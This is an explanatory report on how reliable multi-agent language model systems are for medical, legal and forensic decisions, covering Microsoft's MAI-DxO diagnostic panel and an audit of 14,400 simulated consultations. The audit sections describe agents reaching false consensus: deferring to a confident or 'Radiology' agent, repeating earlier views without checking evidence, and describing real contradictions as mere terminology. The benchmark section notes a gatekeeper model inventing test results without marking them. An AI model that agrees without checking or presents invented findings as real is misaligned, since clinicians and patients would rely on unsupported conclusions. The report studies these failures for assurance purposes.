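# Multi-agent language model systems in medical diagnosis, legal analysis and forensic decisions: reliability and safety assurance

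## How multi-agent systems work and what the three professions need from them

A multi-agent language model system divides one task among several language models, or several copies of the same model, and combines their outputs into a single result. Developers have built such systems for medical diagnosis, for legal research and drafting, and for forensic questions such as the cause of a death. In all three fields, a qualified person has traditionally made the judgement and been accountable for it. A hospital, law firm or court considering such a system therefore needs grounds for relying on its output. Those grounds depend on how the system is built, how mistakes arise and spread within it, and how a mistake affects a patient, client or defendant.

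### Agents, pipelines and panels

A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes answers, summaries and diagnoses by repeating this prediction. It also produces hallucinations, which are statements that its sources or the facts do not support. A common remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents, such as a patient's record or a statute, and gives them to the model before it answers.

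An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, which takes steps towards a goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes the software around the model, which turns the model's text into actions such as a database search, feeds the results back, and stores what has happened so far. The guide uses "agent" only for systems that choose their own next step, and calls a fixed sequence of model calls a workflow. Much of the medical and legal literature applies "agent" to any model with a role and instructions.

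In a multi-agent system, several agents use one another's outputs to produce one result. They may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. Many systems have an orchestrator, which assigns work to the agents and combines their outputs.

A real case makes the arrangements easier to compare. Thomas (2015), in *Mandatory reporting of diagnostic errors*, recounts going to an emergency department with central chest pain, nausea, sweating and pain down her left arm. The physician diagnosed acid reflux and sent her home. Much later, another emergency doctor at the same hospital recognised a heart attack.

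Suppose a hospital gives the notes on such a patient to a single model and asks for the most likely diagnosis and the next step. One call to the model produces one answer, such as "suspected heart attack, record an electrocardiogram now" or "acid reflux". Nothing checks that answer before it is output, so any mistake in it goes uncorrected.

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before. The first might extract the symptoms from the notes, the second list possible diagnoses, the third retrieve clinical guidance on them, the fourth choose tests and the fifth write the recommendation. An advantage is that each job is small enough for a person to inspect separately. But if the first agent leaves out the arm pain, the other four receive a description that fits reflux well, and they can each do their job correctly and still send the patient home. This passing of one agent's mistake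 into the work of later agents and the final result is called error propagation. Reid and colleagues point out that a human colleague might question a dubious figure from an earlier step, whereas an agent typically accepts it as valid.

In a panel, several agents consider the same question and then discuss it, vote, or have an orchestrator merge their views. Three agents with the roles of emergency physician, cardiologist and gastroenterologist would each receive the full notes on the chest pain. If one overlooks the arm pain, the other two still have it in their notes.

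*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares panels of models from different developers to a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The comparison holds only to the extent that the panel members know different things. Two copies of one model instructed to act as a cardiologist and a gastroenterologist have the same training, unlike the real specialists. Li and colleagues also point out that a model reviewing the work of its own model family shares that family's gaps in knowledge, so it tends to pass the errors that most need catching. Mistakes are called correlated errors when agents make them together more often than they would if they erred independently.

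When agents discuss a case, one agent's confident mistake may lead the others to agree with it, even if their first answers were right. This is false consensus, meaning agreement that does not come from independently checking the evidence. Collecting every agent's answer before any of them receives the others' prevents this, but does not fix gaps the agents had from the start.

Practical systems often mix the arrangements, for example with a panel as one stage of a pipeline.

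### What a wrong answer costs and how it comes to light

The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate it to the patient. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, gives an example of how both missed and false diagnoses can cause harm. A patient with a heart attack who goes home with antacids may die without treatment to open a blocked artery, and doctors who mistake heartburn for a heart attack may cause complications by performing an unnecessary invasive procedure.

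Diagnosis is iterative, so clinicians can correct mistakes as test results arrive, treatments work or fail, and patients come back. When a later step makes up for an earlier failure, the National Academies committee calls this a near miss. But the person who made the mistake often doesn't learn of the correction. The National Academies describe errors that a second clinician finds and the first never hears about, and they note that expert reviewers who read the same chart often disagree on whether there was an error. Postmortem examinations, which could settle some of these questions, have become much rarer. This is also a problem for anyone grading a diagnostic system against past cases, because some of the recorded diagnoses are wrong.

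A legal citation is much easier to check. An opponent, a judge or a junior lawyer with access to a law database can find out in minutes whether the case exists. Checking whether it supports the proposition takes longer, because somebody has to read it. Neither check reveals whether the system missed a decisive authority. A lawyer who files invented cases risks sanctions, and the client may lose a sound claim or pay to pursue a hopeless one. Courts hear opposing arguments, and appeals can correct some errors of law, but no opponent tests a letter of advice that never reaches court.

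Mistaken forensic opinions are harder to correct than medical or legal errors. If a pathologist attributes a violent death to natural causes, there may be no investigation, and cremation destroys the evidence that could have shown the mistake. A pathologist's opinion that a natural death was violent may decide a trial. The defence can cross-examine the pathologist and can sometimes commission its own expert, but that expert may have only the pathologist's photographs and samples to work from. A conviction doesn't confirm the opinion, because the opinion helped to produce it. An innocent person can spend years in prison, and those involved in the case may never learn of the error.

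So the same error rate means different things in the three fields. In a field where later events expose mistakes, users can discover that a system is weak and stop using it, but in a field where mistakes stay hidden, most of the evidence of reliability has to exist before the first real case.

### Reliability beyond average accuracy

The usual score for a language model is its average accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to separate reliability from accuracy. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety, which here means only a limit on how severe failures can be.

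Consistency is the degree to which a system repeats its results when run again on the same input. A language model can return different answers to the same input, so a laboratory that submits one file twice might receive two different causes of death. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, q, and score the task as (2q − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and four in five score only 0.36. Five failures in five also score 1, by design, because the score measures only whether the system repeats itself. Accuracy must be measured separately. Robustness extends the idea to inputs that differ only superficially. A diagnosis should not change because "chest pressure" in the notes is reworded as "pressure in the chest".

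Predictability concerns a system's confidence in its answers. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Doctors need to be calibrated too. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* explains that an overconfident physician may stop considering alternatives too early, and an underconfident one may order tests that the patient does not need. Calibration alone is not enough to decide which cases a person should review. A system that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers. Confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property that Rabanser and colleagues measure separately as discrimination.

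Average accuracy also doesn't show how severe the errors are. Two systems that each err on five of a hundred patients with chest pain are equally accurate, even if one orders unnecessary blood tests for five people with reflux and the other sends home five people with heart attacks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure rare and catastrophic failures.

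Law and forensic science also need traceable reasons, because other people are entitled to contest the conclusion. A trace is the stored record of what each agent received, wrote and did. A lawyer can use it to follow a sentence back to the page that supports it, and a defence expert can use it to find the step at which the system left a toxicology result out of the analysis. But a trace is limited as an explanation, because the reasons an agent wrote down may not be what determined its answer.

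Finally, a reliable system refers a case to a person when its own answer is doubtful. How much this matters depends on how people review its outputs. Under sign-off, a qualified person approves every output before it takes effect, while under sampled review they check only some, often afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, since a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Sign-off protects against such failures only if the reviewer has the time and the underlying evidence to disagree.

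### The arithmetic of chains and votes

A little probability explains why dividing a task can make a system either worse or better. Take a pipeline of k steps, each of which goes wrong with probability p. If the steps fail independently, all of them go right with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each step in the five-step chest pain pipeline has a 5% chance of error (p = 0.05), the chance of at least one error in a case is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%.

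The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate and that errors are independent. If errors are not independent, the figure can lie anywhere from 5%, when all five steps fail on the same cases, to 25%, when no two steps fail on the same case. Treating the result as the chance of a wrong final answer also assumes that the task succeeds only if every step does. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a mathematical model of when multi-agent systems help, states this assumption explicitly. A pipeline with a good checking stage would do better because it would catch some errors before they affected the final answer.

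Now take a panel of three agents that answer the same yes-or-no question and settle it by majority. Each is wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The sum is

3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.15 this gives 0.061, so the vote reduces an error rate of 15% to about 6%. The calculation assumes equally good agents, independent errors and a vote count that never fails. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, question the last two assumptions for language models, because the models may share instructions and training data, and another component has to combine their answers. Voting also helps only when p is below one half. At p = 0.6 the majority is wrong about 65% of the time, so a vote increases the error rate on questions that mislead most agents.

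A simple way to include shared mistakes appears in Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. With some probability r the agents all have the same outcome, right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. When they move together, three agents are no better than one and the error rate is p. The overall error is then

rp + (1 − r)(3p² − 2p³).

For p = 0.15 and an illustrative value of r = 0.6, the two parts are 0.090 and 0.024. The total error is about 11%, so most of the benefit of voting is lost. Extra agents can shrink only the second part, so even a thousand of them would leave the error near 9%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that adding copies cannot correct errors in situations that make the whole committee wrong.

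This formula assumes that in each case the agents either are all right or all wrong together, or err independently. Under that assumption, r equals the correlation between any two agents' errors. Anchan and Sen warn that different patterns of dependence can have the same correlation and still lead to different results, so measuring the correlation may not be enough to predict how often the majority is wrong. For example, suppose that about 23% of cases are hard, that each agent errs on 66% of the hard cases independently of the others, and that no agent errs on the rest. Each agent's overall error rate is still 15% and the correlation is still 0.6, but the majority is now wrong in about 17% of cases, more often than a single agent. Hard cases of this kind seem at least as plausible in medicine as a common fault that occurs at random.

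The same arithmetic applies to a natural referral rule, which is to send a case to a person whenever the three agents disagree. With independent errors and p = 0.15, the panel would refer 38% of cases and miss a unanimous wrong answer in only 0.3%. With r = 0.6 in the shared-outcome model, it would refer 15% and miss a unanimous wrong answer in 9%. The correlated panel looks better to a busy department because it refers fewer cases, but it is far more dangerous. Tunctürk and colleagues add that the reviewer can also fail, so any calculation for the whole system should include the reviewer's failure probability.

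The voting threshold need not be a majority, either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines how to choose a threshold when false acceptance and false rejection are not equally harmful. For chest pain, one vote out of three for a heart attack might reasonably be enough to order an electrocardiogram. This lower threshold leads to more unnecessary tests, and it doesn't help when all three agents overlook the same symptom.

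### Testing and assurance

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and recording the results. Assurance is the wider work of giving other people good reason to be confident that the system will perform acceptably in a stated use, through evidence and reasoning they can examine. Tests supply evidence, but someone must still show that it applies to the hospital, law office or laboratory where the system will be used.

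Much of the difficulty lies in the operational profile, which is the mix of cases a system meets in use and how often each occurs. If a system correctly identifies 98% of reflux cases and 80% of heart attacks, its accuracy is 89% on a test set with equal numbers of each. In a department where one in twenty of these patients has a heart attack, its accuracy rises to about 97%, although it still misses one heart attack in five. Neither figure can support a decision to use the system until the hospital has established what mix of patients to expect and how many missed heart attacks it could accept.

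Reid and colleagues treat this as a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures the intended property, covers the relevant cases and predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. For a multi-agent system, the argument must also cover the connections between agents, because good results for each agent separately do not show what happens when one receives another's mistake. Engineers have methods for estimating a whole system's failure rate from evidence about its parts. They may set out the full reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Rabanser and colleagues consider good reliability scores necessary but not sufficient for deployment. Test results also become outdated if a supplier replaces the model that one agent runs on, and Reid and colleagues advise testing the updated agent again.

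## Microsoft's diagnostic panel on 304 published hospital cases

In June 2025 Microsoft announced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a panel of agents that works through difficult medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Its developers built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark to evaluate it, using cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported that the panel solved up to 85.5% of the cases, against 20% for a group of experienced doctors. These figures come from simulations of published cases, not from the care of patients.

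### Five roles played by one model

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had a single language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that best separate the leading diagnoses.
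- Dr. Challenger argues against the favoured diagnosis, points to evidence that doesn't fit, and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After this debate the panel either asks questions, orders tests or, if its confidence is above a threshold, gives a diagnosis. An optional budget tracker estimates the price of the tests before the order goes out, and the panel can cancel some. In a transcript the developers published, the software responds to the diagnosis by asking whether the panel is sure and offering it the chance to investigate further.

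That transcript concerns a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The panel asked fifteen questions in three rounds. It then ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, first and ordered some inexpensive blood tests. Her IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain white blood cells, to the top of its list. It ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation. All three supported Erdheim-Chester disease, the published diagnosis.

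Each role contributes only a line or two to the transcript, all within one message. This is closer to one model writing down several points of view than to a meeting of specialists, and all five roles share that model's gaps in knowledge. It is also unclear how much such a debate affects the conclusion. Researchers have since studied this by auditing simulated consultations.

### A gatekeeper, a judge and a price list

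The benchmark contains 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The person or system making the diagnosis must request everything else from the gatekeeper, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) with the full case file, including the final diagnosis. The gatekeeper gives a finding only in response to a specific request, and it does not interpret results.

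In early trials, many requests were for tests that the original doctors had never ordered. The gatekeeper at first answered "Not Available", but this hinted that the line of inquiry departed from the published case. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent plausible results consistent with the rest of the file, without marking them as invented. Physicians then reviewed 508 replies, both real and invented, for hints and other inappropriate content. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but concluded, after discussing them, that none gave away the diagnosis.

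This review leaves open whether the gatekeeper's replies, even when free of hints, were clearer than the results a hospital would have obtained. In the transcript about the 63-year-old woman, the gatekeeper had the correct diagnosis in its input and invented a normal IgG4 level, biopsy findings and bone X-rays that fitted it neatly. Of the decisive evidence, only the mutation result came from her record. Real biopsies can miss the diseased tissue, and real blood tests can mislead.

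A second model, the judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against a rubric written by physicians. A 5 means the diagnosis is clinically identical to the published diagnosis, or more specific. A 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong, and treatment would be largely the same. A 3 means the general category of disease is right but an error would change the investigations or the outlook. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

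Microsoft's own physicians checked the judge on 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The lower figure is less worrying than it looks, because when most answers are correct, two graders would often agree by chance, and a few disagreements reduce kappa sharply. The physicians and the judge differed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians considered the judge too strict. The judge ran on OpenAI's o3, the same model as the best-performing panel, so the two could share blind spots, a risk Li and colleagues warn about. The check found no sign of leniency, but it was small and done in-house.

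The benchmark also adds up the cost of each investigation. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and each test has a price from a large US health system's 2023 list. The totals leave out travel, waiting time and the risks of invasive procedures.

### Better diagnoses or cheaper ones

Nori and colleagues report accuracy and cost together:

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
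|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors (56 cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with o3, cost-conscious setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Panel with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels with o3, answers merged | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the cost-conscious setting, the panel solved about four more of the 304 cases than o3 did alone and spent about 70% less. Without a budget, it solved about ten more cases than o3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the last setting, which runs several panels in parallel and has another panel choose among their answers, was significantly more accurate than o3 alone. Compared with the cost-conscious setting, it spent about $85,000 more on tests for each additional correct diagnosis.

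The baseline, o3 alone, received a few lines of instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. In the panel, one role had the job of saving money, and some settings added a budget. A single model told to be economical might therefore have achieved some of the same saving. The most accurate setting also merged several attempts at each case, so its gain combines the effect of the roles with the effect of trying more than once.

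In two more restrictive settings, the panel either diagnosed from the opening sentences alone or could ask questions but not order tests. The five settings differ in budget, permitted actions and number of panels, but all use the same roles, so comparing them doesn't show which roles are useful. The developers' evidence for the roles comes from reading cases on which the panel and o3 disagreed. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone investigated a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel listed poisoning in hospital as a possibility in the first round, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. This case illustrates how an explicit list of alternatives can help, but selected cases can't show how often it does.

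The gain was larger on other models. Nori and colleagues ran the panel without a budget on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on average. The gain was statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, and weaker models tended to gain most. The developers suggest that the fixed roles supply a structure for reasoning that weaker models have difficulty producing on their own.

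### How fair was the comparison with doctors?

The 21 doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed requests to the same gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Each completed about 36 cases, for a total of 764 diagnoses. The most accurate doctor diagnosed 41% of cases correctly.

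The doctors could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of the system, add that they had no access to colleagues or textbooks, and defend this as "a fair comparison to raw human performance". The preprint gives a more practical reason: a search could have led the doctors to the published case and its answer. That justifies blocking the web, but the 20% figure still doesn't measure how doctors perform at work, where they look things up and refer difficult patients to specialists. The developers describe the figure as a first approximation. They also ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team, since no single doctor could be expected to master every case in the journal.

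The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept hidden until they finished designing the system, while the table's percentages for the AI systems cover all 304. This difference did not favour the panel, which scored 83.9% on the 56 hidden cases with o3 and no budget, slightly above its overall result. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score. But if the cases are treated as a random sample, 47 correct answers out of 56 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 91%. That range is far above the doctors' result but, with so few cases, too wide to distinguish one version of the panel from another.

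A more serious limitation is that every patient in the benchmark has a disease interesting enough to publish. None is healthy or has a minor complaint that would clear up without treatment. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the panel would give a false alarm. A system that never concluded that a patient was well would not score any lower. In a general practice, where many patients have nothing seriously wrong, this would lead to needless scans, biopsies and worry. The low cost per case doesn't settle the matter, because it was measured only on people who were ill.

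### From exam question to consultation

The benchmark does improve on exam questions, which provide all the relevant facts at once. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentClinic*, measured how much this matters by turning questions from the US medical licensing exam into simulated consultations. One agent plays the patient, another supplies examination and test results, and a third compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. The system being tested is a single doctor agent, which has 20 turns to reach a diagnosis.

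By November 2023, language models had scored 90.2% on exam questions of this type. In the consultations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the 11 models, at 62.1%, and GPT-4 scored about 52%. Some models fell to less than a tenth of their exam accuracy. Exam scores were only weakly related to consultation scores, so a hospital could not use the exam to choose a model for the clinic.

Part of the reason is that the doctor agent doesn't obtain all the facts. Schmidgall and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4's consultations and found that it had obtained 67% of the relevant information on average, 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. Halving the number of turns to 10 reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 25%, partly because it often gave no diagnosis at all. Increasing it to 30 turns also reduced accuracy, to 43%, which Schmidgall and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of handling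 a longer conversation.

The result also depended on which model simulated the patient. GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, and 46% when Mixtral, an open model, did. So a benchmark of this kind partly measures its simulator. Information is especially easy to get from Microsoft's gatekeeper, which answers in precise clinical language and can supply a result for any test, whereas real patients forget dates and leave out symptoms. AgentClinic's results don't show how large this effect would be for MAI-DxO, because its models have since been superseded and it didn't test a panel. They aren't a good guide to human performance either, because only three doctors took part.

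### Peer review and newer models

The peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*. It answers one of the main objections by including generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. They solved 36% of the journal cases, compared with about 22% for those without references. The panel solved 83.2% of the same cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, so access to references closes only a minority of the gap. The comparison still omits the specialists and hospital teams who would usually handle such cases.

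With newer models, choosing a stronger model improved accuracy more than adding the panel did. On the journal cases, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% at an estimated $8,400 per case, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Adding the panel raised its score by about four points and saved about $3,000 per case. The panel helped Google's less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%, but that was still well below GPT-5 alone.

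GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, does not fit this pattern. Inc. Russia reports that it scored only 72% alone, below the older GPT-5, and nearly 87% with the panel, so a newer model is not always better at this task when given the same brief instructions. This counts against the 2025 preprint's claim that a design that works with any model spares hospitals from having to keep up with each new release, because the system would still need retesting after each change of model.

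The *Science* study added 325 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. The panel scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. But on these cases the panel did not significantly improve accuracy or cost over GPT-5 alone, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Inc. Russia reports Microsoft's explanation that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy.

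That limit depends partly on the accuracy of the records. Libnanews' *Diagnóstico médico* reports that doctors reviewed 71 cases from the full set of 488 and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. If the unreviewed records contained errors at the same rate, nearly a fifth of their reference diagnoses would be wrong. A system that diagnosed every patient correctly might then score not much above 80%, and the test could hardly distinguish a very good system from a better one. The emergency set also leaves the false-alarm problem unsolved, because it includes only patients the hospital admitted and leaves out those the emergency doctors sent home.

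MAI-DxO did less well in an outside test. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own diagnostic system with MAI-DxO and with plain models on 200 cases based on exam questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV. Each system was run on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3. The MAI-DxO panel had a lower success rate than the same model alone in five of the six combinations of model and case set, and it spent more on tests in five of the six. With Llama-3.3 on the MIMIC-IV hospital records, the panel's success rate was 30.8%, compared with 50.3% for the model alone, and 57.2% of its diagnoses were rated harmful, compared with 22.0%.

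Tan and colleagues think that the panel's complicated instructions require a model that follows instructions well, and that the clutter in real clinical notes confuses the debate. If so, the panel can either help or harm a weaker model's performance, contrary to the pattern in Microsoft's own results. Their evidence needs some caution because they were promoting a competing system, language models played the patient and graded the answers, and their version of MAI-DxO may differ from the original, which Microsoft had described in 2025 as a research demonstration that was not publicly available. Still, their hospital cases and Microsoft's emergency cases come from the same database, and neither team found a significant benefit from the panel on those cases. So far, the panel has shown clear benefits only on the journal's diagnostic puzzles.

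No evidence from use on patients has yet settled this question. In 2025 King and Nori stated that MAI-DxO was not approved for clinical use and would first need safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* still describes MAI-DxO's results as coming from research settings. Microsoft has meanwhile given some US subscribers a preview of Copilot Health, a consumer service that combines health records with data from wearable devices. It is also developing a separate health model with the Mayo Clinic, due in 2027.

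The next step for MAI-DxO is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Patients who consent will interact with the system during their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Google has already tested AMIE in real visits with doctors watching. Інше ТВ's *Не тільки страшилки. ШІ від Microsoft ставить діагноз точніше за лікарів* (2026) reports that Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health work, planned to begin hospital testing within two months. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). That schedule leaves little time to find out how the panel performs on patients who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong.

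## What an audit of 14,400 simulated medical consultations found

The accuracy figures for MAI-DxO don't show whether its five roles corrected one another's mistakes or simply agreed. Finding out requires reading the traces, and a panel produces far too many for people to read them all. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, had a language model do most of the reading. Their method, MedAgentAudit, checked 14,400 runs of medical multi-agent systems for ten kinds of failure. They concluded that the agents often reached agreement through repetition and deference, with little independent checking of the evidence.

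### Six systems, 600 questions and one auditor

In these consultations, agents discussed multiple-choice questions and had all the available information from the start, with no real or simulated patient involved. Zhu and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of six public datasets. MedQA's questions come from the US medical licensing exam, PubMedQA's are about the abstracts of research papers, and MedXpertQA's are harder specialist questions with ten options each. The other three datasets contain questions about images. PathVQA covers pathology specimens and slides, and VQA-RAD and SLAKE cover X-rays and scans.

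Each question went through six multi-agent systems:

- ColaCare gives its agents fixed specialist roles. A lead agent merges their analyses, the specialists review the result, and another agent makes the decision.
- MedAgents recruits specialists to suit the question and has them review a merged report until they agree or reach a limit on rounds.
- MAC, short for Multi-Agent Conversation, has general medical experts discuss the question until a supervisor decides that they agree.
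- ReConcile lets each agent read the others' answers and revise its own, then takes a vote weighted by confidence.
- HealthcareAgent produces a preliminary analysis, which other agents check for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.
- MDAgents sorts questions by difficulty. It sends easy ones to a single agent and harder ones to a group of specialists or a series of teams.

Each system ran on four models. For text, these were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Qwen-3. For images, GLM-4.6V replaced DeepSeek, and a vision version of Qwen-3 replaced the text version. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The 14,400 runs cover only 600 distinct questions, each run on six systems with four models.

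All the agents in a run used the same model, so together they had no more knowledge than that model has alone. This isolates the effect of the arrangement. But the audit did not test panels of different models, which ReConcile was designed to use.

To draw up the list of failures, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 traces from the six systems. GPT-5.2 read 720 of them and proposed labels for the errors, citing passages as evidence. Two clinical experts merged these labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently annotated 360 further traces and found no other types. They agreed well on which failures were present, with an average kappa of 0.76.

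In the main audit, Gemini-3-Flash checked the relevant part of the trace at fixed points in each run and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a particular failure had occurred. The agents never received these verdicts, so the audit could not change their answers.

### From a misread label to a unanimous answer

The earliest failure is an observation that the source doesn't support. The auditor flagged at least one in 16.63% of cases. The rate was 23% to 36% on the three image datasets, compared with 3% to 8% on the text datasets.

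In one PathVQA case, such an error spread from one agent to the others. The first agent mistook the label in a picture of a specimen for a "surgical clamp" and thought the picture showed an operation, but it still chose the correct answer, A. The other agents adopted its false description, and the discussion ended with unanimous agreement on B, which was wrong. Checking only the first agent's answer would not have caught the mistake, which was in its description of the picture. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the votes and any dissenting reasons, but no agent dissented at the end of this discussion, so only another look at the picture would have revealed the error.

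The auditor also flagged agents in 4.59% of cases for answering without using the image or avoiding the question about it. One agent had to identify a structure marked in an image but replied with a general statement about amyloid, a type of protein deposit.

Some systems choose specialist roles to suit the question. The auditor considered their choice unsuitable in 22.71% of cases, and in 79% of cases with pathology images. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. A suitable role didn't guarantee specialist reasoning. In 42.73% of cases, at least one agent gave a generic reply where the auditor expected specialist knowledge. One internal medicine agent described a specimen as "reddish" and "moist" without assessing whether it showed bleeding.

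The most frequent failure was repetition of initial views, which occurred in 98.42% of cases. The auditor recorded it when an agent read its colleagues' contributions but added no new information and corrected nothing. In one PubMedQA case, the agents had to judge a study that compared ultrasound with anatomical landmarks for guiding a procedure. Ultrasound made no difference in 188 patients and helped only in the other 52, so the correct answer was "maybe". The first analyses treated the benefit in the smaller group as if it answered the overall question, and the reviewing agent repeated the error.

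The 98.42% rate sounds worse than it is, partly because a case counts if any one of its several agents repeats itself even once. The rate for individual contributions is 86.89%. Repetition is also harmless when the first answer is right. On MedQA, the auditor found it in 99% of cases, yet the systems running on GPT-5.2 answered at least 92% of those questions correctly. The figure is more useful for judging the value of a second round, because an agent that repeats its earlier view without returning to the evidence adds almost no support for that view.

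However, review can work. In a case about a study of intubation in a helicopter, a reviewing agent examined the study and raised two new points. It noted that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss the two in which the tube had gone into the oesophagus, and it questioned whether the study had covered other difficulties of working in a helicopter.

Sometimes the agents contradicted each other and carried on regardless. The auditor found such unresolved conflicts in 9.33% of cases.

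### How the final answer takes shape

The remaining failures occur when an agent merges the discussion or makes the decision. The most common is authority bias, found in 28.76% of cases, in which the deciding agent accepts a claim because of the speaker's role, or because the reply is long and full of technical terms, without checking it against the case. In a discussion of a pelvic CT scan, two specialists still chose answer A in the second round, but the merging agent followed the agent labelled "Radiology" and chose B. Doctors in a hospital have good reason to defer to a radiologist about a scan, because the radiologist has years of relevant training, but the "Radiology" agent in these systems runs on the same model as the other agents.

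The auditor found the opposite mistake, following the majority when the minority is right, in 5.11% of cases. In one VQA-RAD case, an agent with a radiology role correctly noticed that the brain's fluid-filled ventricles were enlarged. Two others read them as normal, and the merging agent kept the majority's answer. The merging agent needs to examine the image again, because always deferring to the specialist or to the majority would be unsafe.

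Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one MedXpertQA case, three specialist agents all chose option E but relied on conflicting rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The merging agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Counting votes cannot detect this kind of false consensus. The auditor flagged overlooked contradictions in 5.48% of cases. In 18.53% of the cases where it could compare rounds, it also found that the system had reversed its conclusion between rounds without new evidence.

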